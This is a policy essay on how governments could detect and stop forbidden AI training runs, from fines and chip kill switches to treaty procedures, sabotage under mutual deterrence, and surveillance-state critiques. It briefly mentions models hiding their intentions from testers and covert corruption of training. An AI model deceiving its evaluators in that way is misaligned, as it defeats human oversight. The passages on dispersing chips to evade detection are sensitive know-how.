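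Governments have begun to use these methods. In March 2025, US officials told Axios that the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The Guardian reported the same month that Israeli military intelligence had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. Scher's 2026 proposals rely on the same savings, since AI systems would be the first to read code and chatbot conversations. These examples show that bulk analysis is affordable but not that it is accurate, and none involved a search for hidden training.

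States differ greatly in what they could collect. China already requires people to register phone numbers and internet accounts under their real names, controls its internet's links to the rest of the world, and introduced a voluntary national internet ID in July 2025. The United States has very capable intelligence agencies, and Scher and colleagues note that it already conducts extensive surveillance, including of some Americans. But it relies more on private companies' records than China does, and courts limit what the police may demand. Since 2018, police have generally needed a warrant for a person's phone location history.

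A weak state may be unable to watch its territory, let alone its population. Bostrom points out that many governments struggle to control organized crime. A 16-chip site needs only a modest power supply and an ordinary internet connection, so a project could place some of its sites where the police are weakest. Bostrom argues that, for the most dangerous technologies, a single state without adequate controls would endanger everyone. If so, a worldwide system would need outsiders to watch the people of countries that could not or would not watch them themselves.

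Mass surveillance could help a state enforce limits on its own people, but even with more capacity it would give other states little assurance about that government's conduct. China or the United States could watch its citizens closely and still run a secret project, and the people doing the watching would report to the government that rivals suspect.

### Phones and home computers

At present, limits on hardware hardly affect consumers. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and that nobody would reach the limit by keeping a few old game consoles. Consumer devices would become a problem if people joined many of them together, or if training methods became so efficient that one device was enough.

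*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) proposes training models on idle consumer devices, billions of which have suitable processors. A precedent is BOINC, a system through which some 600,000 volunteers lent about a million computers to scientific projects such as the search for extraterrestrial signals.

The number of phones a training run would need is easy to underestimate. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 60,700. It treats 30 phones as equal to one H100 because it rates the H100 at 59 trillion operations per second. The chip's 16-bit rating is 990 trillion, which makes the ratio about 500 to one and raises the estimate to roughly a million phones.

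A frontier run would take even more phones. A good phone performs about 2 trillion operations per second, or 6.3 × 10^19 in a year at full speed, so a 10^26-FLOP run would take 1.6 million phones running nonstop for a year. If they ran only while charging, and well below their rated speed, they might do a tenth as much computation, and the run would take 16 million phones.

Coordination makes it much worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, N devices need

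1.5^(log₈ N)

times as much compute as a single site. For 10,000 devices the factor is 6. For hundreds of millions it exceeds 40, and the number of phones required rises to about 900 million. This stretches the rule far beyond the experiments behind it, and it ignores the fact that a large model would not fit in a phone's memory. Nobody could assemble such a network in secret.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the researcher Ege Erdil's earlier judgment that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument, but its training used 200 times less compute than a 10^26 FLOP run.

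The reassurance is weaker at low thresholds. By the same calculation, a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need about 3 million phones, only three times the number of computers in BOINC. A popular app or a computer virus can reach that many devices. Memory would still be a serious obstacle, because the model in the 32-chip example has 91 billion parameters and would take up at least 91 gigabytes.

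In the long run, a single machine is the greater worry. A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed does about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The compute needed for a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would have to fall 40,000-fold before the card could train a model with that capability in a year. That would take 4.6 years if the requirement fell tenfold each year, or 26 years if training efficiency improved by 50% a year, as assumed under a research ban. The card's limited memory could make either period longer.

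Scher and colleagues have no solution for that stage. They write that it is "unclear whether consumer computers even could be monitored", and that doing so would be morally undesirable. The obvious technical approach is to make every device refuse unapproved AI software. The closest precedent, according to Scher, is digital rights management, the locks that media companies put on music and films, and it has a poor record. A lock on AI software would also have to work on devices that owners could take apart at home. One owner who broke it could publish the method, and older computers would not have the lock at all.

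## What a government can do about a violation

A government that finds a forbidden training run still has to stop it. Developers will hold back only if they expect to lose more from being discovered than they would gain from succeeding. Governments can respond with anything from fines to air strikes, but most of the legal powers now in force concern the release of models, and few could halt training.

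### From fines to air strikes

The table lists ten responses in rough order of severity.

| Response | Legal basis | Speed | Whom or what it reaches | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | Months to years | Companies with money in the jurisdiction | European fining power dates from August 2026 |
| License refusal | Export law for chips; only proposals for training | Immediate | Developers who apply | Routine for chip exports |
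| Court order | A law that the developer is breaking | Days | Anyone the court can name | Held back a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb for six months in 1979 |
| Criminal charges | Export law; no crime of training a large model | A year or more | People the police can arrest | Guilty pleas by chip smugglers |
| Loss of chips or cloud access | Export law | Hours for rented chips, years for owned ones | Companies that depend on American suppliers | Halted the Chinese company ZTE within weeks in 2018 |
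| Remote shutdown | None yet | Hours to weeks | Chips with a built-in lock | None for AI chips |
| Seizure | Warrants at home; a treaty abroad | Hours, once the police know the place | Chips at known sites | American authorities have seized smuggled chips |
| Sanctions | National law; UN Security Council | Years | States and their companies | Over eight years from the first UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear program to the 2015 deal |
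| Sabotage | Disputed claims of self-defense | Months or years of preparation | Known sites, even underground | Destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 |
| Military strike | Disputed claims of self-defense | Hours to days | Known sites within range | Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 |

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would add less than 1% to that cost. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, more than ten times the cost of the run. Both laws penalize developers for neglecting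 duties such as reporting, not for training a large model.

A court order can work within days, but a judge needs a law to enforce. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order held until September, when the government dropped the case because similar material had appeared elsewhere. The law behind the order treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, and Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. The same question may arise with AI. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any system that licenses them. An order to stop training would probably face a weaker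 free-speech objection than an order not to publish, since it would restrict the use of machines.

Criminal charges apply to people, not machines. Breaking American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which should worry anyone who lives where police can arrest them. But prosecution takes time. The Houston smugglers began shipping chips in 2024, and prosecutors announced their guilty pleas more than a year later. In a year, the roughly 5,000 chips in that case could have done 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft would require every member state to punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

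Cutting off supplies can be faster and harsher than a fine. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. The ban ended in July, after President Trump intervened and ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion. An AI developer that rents its chips could lose access to them even faster, but one that owns them could finish its current training run and would be affected only when it needed replacements.

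### Chips that need permission to keep running

A remote shutdown would stop the computation. The manufacturer would build a lock into each chip that lets it run for a set time, such as a month. To keep running after that, the chip would need a new code with the authority's digital signature. If the owner broke the rules, the authority would send no more codes, and the chip would stop when the last one expired. The authority would not have to find the chips or enter the building where they were kept, so this could work against hidden chips.

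The codes have to expire quickly compared with the length of a training run. Ten thousand H100s that had just received a one-month code could do another 10^25 FLOP before it expired, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. With a one-day code, they could do only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

An owner with enough time might remove the lock, as with other rules built into chips, and the millions of chips already in use don't have one. Anyone who held or stole the signing key could also switch off another country's AI services. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that its H20 chips had such a function. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. Joint control of the lock might ease the suspicion, but each government could then block the other from using it.

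### What the law can stop today

A government can discourage the training of a model by banning its sale, which removes much of the reason to train it. A sales ban is less effective when the training itself is dangerous, or when a developer can profit from the model without selling it. A company could use a dangerous model in-house for AI research, and thieves could steal the weights before any release.

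The European Union's powers mostly concern the release of a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It can also ask for measures to reduce a serious risk, but the Act gives it no explicit power to halt a training run. California's SB 53 gives the state information about large models but no power to block them.

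American federal policy follows the same pattern. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers voluntarily give the government access to certain "covered frontier models" for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance approval for developing or distributing models. A developer that skipped the tests would break no rule, and the tests would begin only after the main training was over.

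### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

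The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. After seeing a demonstration of the method, the company said it revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had shown the model to the government before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), but this cooperation under the voluntary framework had not protected the company.

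The legal basis was export control. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never on this scale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

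Both grounds are open to challenge. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

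The government began lifting the controls on 26 June, when it let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce lifted the remaining controls in time for Fable 5 to return on 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*). Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the ban was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

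The episode was impressively fast, with two models becoming unavailable worldwide within hours of a letter. But Anthropic was about as easy a target as possible. It is an American company with a known address, it ran the models on machines it controlled, and it obeyed. The same letter would have achieved little against published weights, which developers no longer control, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

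The letter did not forbid Anthropic to train another model, but it could have slowed training because it covered foreign employees, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading, companies might need licenses for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems. This may be the closest the US government now comes to having power over training. A company could avoid it by staffing a project with Americans.

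Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the order the same mandatory approval system that the President had just disclaimed, with even less process. It also notes that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whatever the government's motive in June, a developer that can't tell whether it is being punished for creating a danger or because of a grudge doesn't know what to avoid, so secret standards weaken deterrence as well as fairness. In October the testing framework was still unpublished, and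 Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

### A law that could block training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving the government explicit power over training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a slowdown. His proposed law would have five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and a general limit on the pace of the frontier.

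Under Amodei's proposal, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments". It would have to follow a defined procedure, which Amodei wants in order to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they might notice a forbidden run as it began. Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

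Deciding what to block is difficult because testers can examine a finished model, but before a run starts they have only a plan and a forecast. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. An official could hardly prove in court that a model nobody had trained yet would cause that much harm. Treaty proposals avoid this problem by banning runs above a fixed number of FLOP, a crude rule that officials can apply before a run starts.

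Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a similar worry about Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. Karpf agrees that competition pushes companies to take risks, but he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry's leader should design the limits on the industry's pace.

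The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a slower race could preserve the leader's position. But some of the proposals would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest model, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed its next training run from November to January. It also lost two models to government power in June. Whether the law amounts to capture depends on the details, especially who sets the thresholds and whether the companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

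Altman and Musk had welcomed the September essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised comprehensive legislation, though one scholar Stanton quotes expects a presidential veto. A draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). California may act first with a bill that would set the state's own "speed limits", according to *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026).

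### Violations abroad: the steps in the MIRI draft

No domestic law can stop a training run in another country. Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another member of a violation notifies that member and the coalition. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council can gather evidence and approve an inspection.

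If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include seizing chips, cyberattacks on the project and military strikes. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

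Under the draft, an attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The attacker may not annex territory or try to change the target's government. The other members promise not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression, and the Council reviews it afterward.

The United States and China both hold vetoes, so the Council is unlikely to condemn either. But the draft lets any member act on credible evidence without the Council's approval, so a veto does not protect either country from the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement could stop a state from defending itself as it saw fit. They write the threat into the treaty because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen. The draft therefore combines a strong threat with a weak process for judging violations,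 and the two most powerful members would have to trust each other's evidence.

The deadlines are very short by diplomatic standards but may still be too long. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled them, allows ten days for an explanation. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state needs to build a bomb once it stops obeying the rules. For AI, the equivalent depends on how many chips the state already has. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and reach 10^26 in 29 days. With 10,000 chips, those times are three days and almost ten months. The process could finish long before 10,000 chips completed a frontier-scale run, but a state that seized its own largest data centers would leave its rivals only weeks to respond.

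Destroying the chips would greatly lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build them. They decided against destroying the chips because people would no longer be able to use existing AI models, and they rely on monitoring and a quick response to make up for the shorter breakout time.

The cited precedents show how differently the measures perform. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear program in 2006 and lifted most of them after the 2015 deal. In the meantime, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. Sanctions helped bring about the deal, but that took nine years, and a training run lasts months. Sanctions are therefore better suited to a country that is still collecting chips than to one that has started to train.

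### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think rivals will restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares to attack another because both would be destroyed.

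Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state rushing to build superintelligence to dominate the others would either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. The rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and in the researchers' view they easily could, by means ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centers. This threat should deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, and they propose measures to keep it stable.

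Sabotage is meant to stop the other side before it succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation, which this threat is named after, punishes an attack that has already happened. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable, because the saboteur gains something by carrying it out. But the saboteur also has to act in time and judge correctly what the other side is doing.

A bid for dominance through AI could be harder to recognize than a nuclear launch because it could look like ordinary business. The same data center can serve customers in the morning and automate AI research in the afternoon. AI also advances in small steps, so no single training run is obviously the one that a rival can't tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should make data centers more transparent and tell each other in advance how they would respond to specific actions. The treaty proposals would set a compute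 threshold, which could mark where tolerable training ends. But training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, and rivals who set the threshold too high would discover their mistake late.

Escalation is a more serious danger. A missile strike on a data center in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, whose leaders would have to guess whether more strikes were coming. The reply is that states would begin with covert sabotage, and that building data centers far from cities would limit deaths if states did use missiles. Amodei also mentions that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help prevent misunderstandings. These measures reduce the risk, but they depend on restraint from leaders who believe they are about to lose a contest for world power. A state that expects sabotage may also strike first at whatever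 its rival would use to carry it out.

A state that fears attack can also spread its chips over many places or put them underground. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons program. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and the United States attacked the plant with its heaviest conventional bombs in 2025. Cyberattacks can partly overcome these defenses. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by American and Israeli agencies, broke centrifuges in underground halls that had no internet connection, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

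AI projects may recover even faster. Developers can restart a crashed run from its latest checkpoint, so they lose only the work done since then. To set a project back further, saboteurs would have to destroy the chips or corrupt the training so subtly that the developer kept building on bad results. Such corruption would require access to the project that is hard to get and keep. Dispersing a project across more sites makes it slower and more expensive. MAIM is therefore most convincing while a bid for dominance needs a few enormous sites. It becomes less convincing as those sites shrink, because smaller sites are harder to find and therefore harder to sabotage.

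Hendrycks and colleagues recommend countering terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI services. They do not rely on sabotage against terrorists, who may have no data center to threaten.

### How likely must discovery be?

Suppose a violator gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if the authorities catch it, and that they catch it with probability p. A violator that weighs gains and losses equally will hold back if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

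p × L > (1 − p) × G, which gives p > G / (G + L).

To deter a violation, the chance of detection must exceed 50% if the prize equals the penalty, and 90% if the prize is worth nine times the penalty. Three independent detection methods that each have a 50% chance of finding a project would together find it 87.5% of the time, which falls short of 90%. Four would find it about 94% of the time.

The formula shows how much the size of a fine matters. If a company expects to gain $100 million from a hidden violation, California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter it only if the chance of discovery were above 99%. The European maximum, which is $1.5 billion for the company with a turnover of $50 billion, would deter it if the chance were just over 6%. No fine could match the value of lasting military superiority. To deter a state that seeks it, the penalty has to include the loss of the state's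 chips or something worse, or detection has to be nearly certain.

Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment, p, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that someone then acts. If governments respond to only half of the violations they find, p cannot rise above 50%, however good their satellites are. Any prize larger than the penalty is then worth the risk. A coalition that doubts its own willingness to act may therefore gain more from agreeing on automatic sanctions than from better sensors.

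Fear of the technology helps. Suppose the violator believes that its project has a probability q of ending in a disaster that would cost it D. Its expected gain from an undetected project is then not G but

(1 − q) × G − q × D.

With a 10% chance of a disaster five times as bad as the prize is good, the expected gain falls to 0.4 × G. A prize that was worth nine times the penalty is now worth 3.6 times the penalty, and the chance of punishment needed to deter a violation drops from 90% to 78%. If the disaster is nine times as bad, the expected gain is zero and no threat is needed to deter the violator. This is why Scher and colleagues expect governments to cooperate once their leaders understand the danger, but still want force in reserve for leaders who don't believe in it.

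Fear of a disaster can also lead a government to build the system itself. If it expects its rival to build the system anyway, abstaining will not protect it from the disaster, and it may prefer to take the risk itself for a chance of control. Inspections help even if they never catch anyone, because they show a frightened government that its rival is not racing to build the system.

The calculation gets much worse if the authorities discover the project after training has finished. They can still punish the violator, but it has the model, and copies of the weights may be anywhere. If it keeps a fraction k of the prize when caught, deterrence requires

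p > G / (G × (1 − k) + L).

If the prize is nine times the penalty, a violator that can keep more than a ninth of the prize will not be deterred, even if it is certain to be caught. The penalty would have to exceed what the model is still worth to its owner, and the authorities would have to keep the penalty in place for as long as the model was useful. They could reduce the model's worth by taking away the chips it runs on, though a few servers may be enough to run it. A threat to use force after the violation is also much less credible if the new model is itself a weapon.

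## Does enforcement lead to a surveillance state?

Many critics worry less about the fines, shutdowns and air strikes that threaten people who train forbidden models than about what enforcement would mean for everyone else. A government that can find and stop any training run must know a lot about who is computing what, and it could use that knowledge against journalists or political opponents. People who warn of a surveillance state may mean that enforcement already requires mass surveillance, that it will require it once training is cheap enough, or that governments will extend whatever powers they get. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and a safeguard designed for one may do nothing about the rest.

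### The case against enforcement

The most serious critics accept that AI could be dangerous. They argue that a worldwide ban needs an authority strong enough to overrule any country that wants to break it. If a tyrant captured that authority, no free country would remain to resist it or take in refugees. Some opponents of a pause therefore treat permanent global tyranny as an existential risk comparable to extinction. They also judge a pause by what governments would actually impose, including the loopholes and political fights, which may differ greatly from what its advocates design.

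Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher of the same surname) gave the fullest version of the argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He saw a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Lawmakers might intend this from the start, or they might keep extending a temporary pause. Germany, for example, planned a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, but it became part of a complete phase-out. He argued that an AI pause would be especially hard to end, because a model might hide its intentions even from careful testers, so nobody could prove that a new one was safe. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so a longer pause would mean a bigger jump in capability when developers could use them.

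Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, Matthew Barnett thinks it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which is also the limit in the MIRI draft. That much computation cost about $1 million when he wrote. Even if a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, he thinks normal price declines might cancel that out within a decade. A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to stop countries from becoming tax havens, which is much less tempting. He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state", though he is unsure. He does not accuse pause advocates of wanting a police state, and he would prefer one to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.

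His historical examples show that temporary bans can last, but not that enforcing them takes a police state. Germany did not have to watch its citizens to keep reactors closed, because nobody can run a nuclear power station in secret. The same is true of the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which he also cites. The need for a police state comes from his other premise, that training will become cheap enough to hide. A ban would require one only if it were still in force by then.

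Defenders of chip controls often point to uranium, which governments have controlled for decades without spying on the public. Critics reply that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a state can guard the uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. An AI chip can run almost any program, so a state that wants to prevent dangerous uses has to look at the harmless ones too. One critic, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the riskiest work while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. Power sensors have since weakened that conclusion, because they can distinguish training from inference in laboratory tests, though they can't distinguish a dangerous conversation from a harmless one. The comparison with uranium is therefore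 much better for limits on training than for limits on use.

Also in 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited Shavit's design for checking data centers in a post titled *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*. A reader pointed out in reply that Shavit had described a research project, not a finished system. The reader predicted that once developers could train models over the internet, proposals to watch only data centers would fail and more invasive ones would follow. The reader also doubted that governments would choose a method that protected privacy, even if one existed, and argued that if AI systems came to do most of the thinking that matters, a government that decided which systems could exist would control the most important resource on earth.

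### What Plan A proposes

The argument picked up again on 9 July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published Plan A. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A is a story in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the project puts the chance of anything like this happening at 3% to 15%.

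In the story, the deal begins in 2029. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are the first to declare them. Within a year, the authorities have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800 of them, worth roughly $18 million. All new training stops during that year, while existing models keep running in data centers fitted with devices that check for training. People who hand over untraced chips get cash and amnesty. Training restarts in 2030 under a rising limit on capability, and companies must publish almost all their research.

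Eventually, chips in data centers would carry software that let either the American or the Chinese government halt them, according to Astral Codex Ten. China would also build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country could easily seize the other's. Rodriguez and Cox emphasize that Plan A has no world regulator. Governments would remain in charge of the companies on their own territory, and other countries would check the results. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost several billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

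These rules do not apply to small owners. The smallest company that has to account for its chips in the first year has 175 times as many as the MIRI draft would allow in an unregistered cluster. People could still buy phones and laptops without a license. If production grew so much that governments introduced the permits described earlier, buyers would pay more.

Plan A bans the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but the police would not search anyone's computer for old ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains that users would lose the only kind of model that can truly belong to them, since any other model is a service that a company can restrict or withdraw. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project justifies the ban by arguing that removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less compute than training a dangerous model from published code.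 Publishing the research is meant to give people some of the benefits of open weights, because any company with enough compute could then build a comparable model.

### Controlled medicines and bank checks

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to Plan A, compares its chip rules to the American rules on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Those rules apply to factories and pharmacies, and most other people don't notice them. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying their regulations are. He also guesses that the general fall in chip prices would soon offset any increase.

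In one respect the medicine rules are more intrusive than Plan A. Pharmacies record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can consult, whereas a chip register stops at the data center. But the United States regulates cocaine under the same law as Xanax, and Alexander mentions the no-knock raids and street searches that came with the ban on cocaine. Police need such methods because cocaine is easy to hide and its sellers don't register. The chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be hard to hide, like a Xanax factory, but a few dozen gaming cards in a garage would be more like cocaine. Alexander's comparison therefore supports his argument if the threshold is high, but a threshold low enough to cover those cards would make it support his critics instead.

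Alexander also points out that banks already check their customers and report suspicious payments to the government, and few people call this tyranny. Exporters of AI chips to China have had similar duties since January. However, bank reporting also shows how a rule can expand without anyone voting to extend it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury chose that figure in the early 1970s, and nobody raised it for more than fifty years, though prices rose nearly eightfold. As a result, the rule came to cover much smaller sums, in real terms, than originally intended.

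A fixed training threshold would come to cover more people in the same way. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million today. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the same run will cost about $26,000 in ten years, and a rule written for companies will also apply to individuals.

His last comparison is with chatbots. In February 2026, someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned months earlier for posts about gun violence killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees had debated whether to warn the police, and the company had decided against it. Companies already review some private conversations, while Plan A calls for consumer services that do not store them at all. His critics disagree with him most on this point.

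### The quarrel over private conversations

A service with zero data retention keeps no record of what users type or what the model replies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A offers very little of this protection. Governments would tap data centers' optical cables to check what the centers are doing, which would give them physical access to the traffic as plain text. According to this critique, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with full zero retention, and another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic version. The limit for services with no such protection would be 100 billion. If the world used its full allowance, protected services would have about 0.1% of the computing power, and a government that could read the rest could read nearly everything in an economy that ran on AI.

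One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing and without the ban on open weights. This is a large concession, because it means the features critics most dislike are not essential. The author also thought surveillance would be worse without a deal, since fewer companies would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. Another reader answered that two governments able to agree on Plan A could just as easily agree on a version without the privacy rules. Alexander similarly worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights and drop the duty to publish algorithms.

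Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A's monitoring would catch governments that cheat on the deal but would not stop them from abusing it. He says the plan "hands to the state the very structures needed for deep repression and control". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already look inside data centers, commandeer companies under emergency law and block models through export controls. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can see now.

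The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June supports the first part of that answer. But a commenter on the response pointed out that a government loses political support when it uses these powers, and may lose in court. Permanent taps would remove much of these obstacles. The second part works better for research than for conversations, because publishing training code exposes the company, not the users whose chatbot traffic more governments would be able to read.

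### Whom the state watches at each scale

The table shows whom a government would have to watch to enforce a limit on training at each size of installation.

| H100-equivalents | People and organizations watched | What the watchers learn | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | The largest AI and cloud companies; states | Size and type of training runs; almost everything if inspectors live on site | Rival states, for espionage; a government that wants to punish a company |
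| 10,000 | Other cloud companies, well-funded startups, national laboratories | Location, power use, type of work, names of large customers | Officials who want influence over companies |
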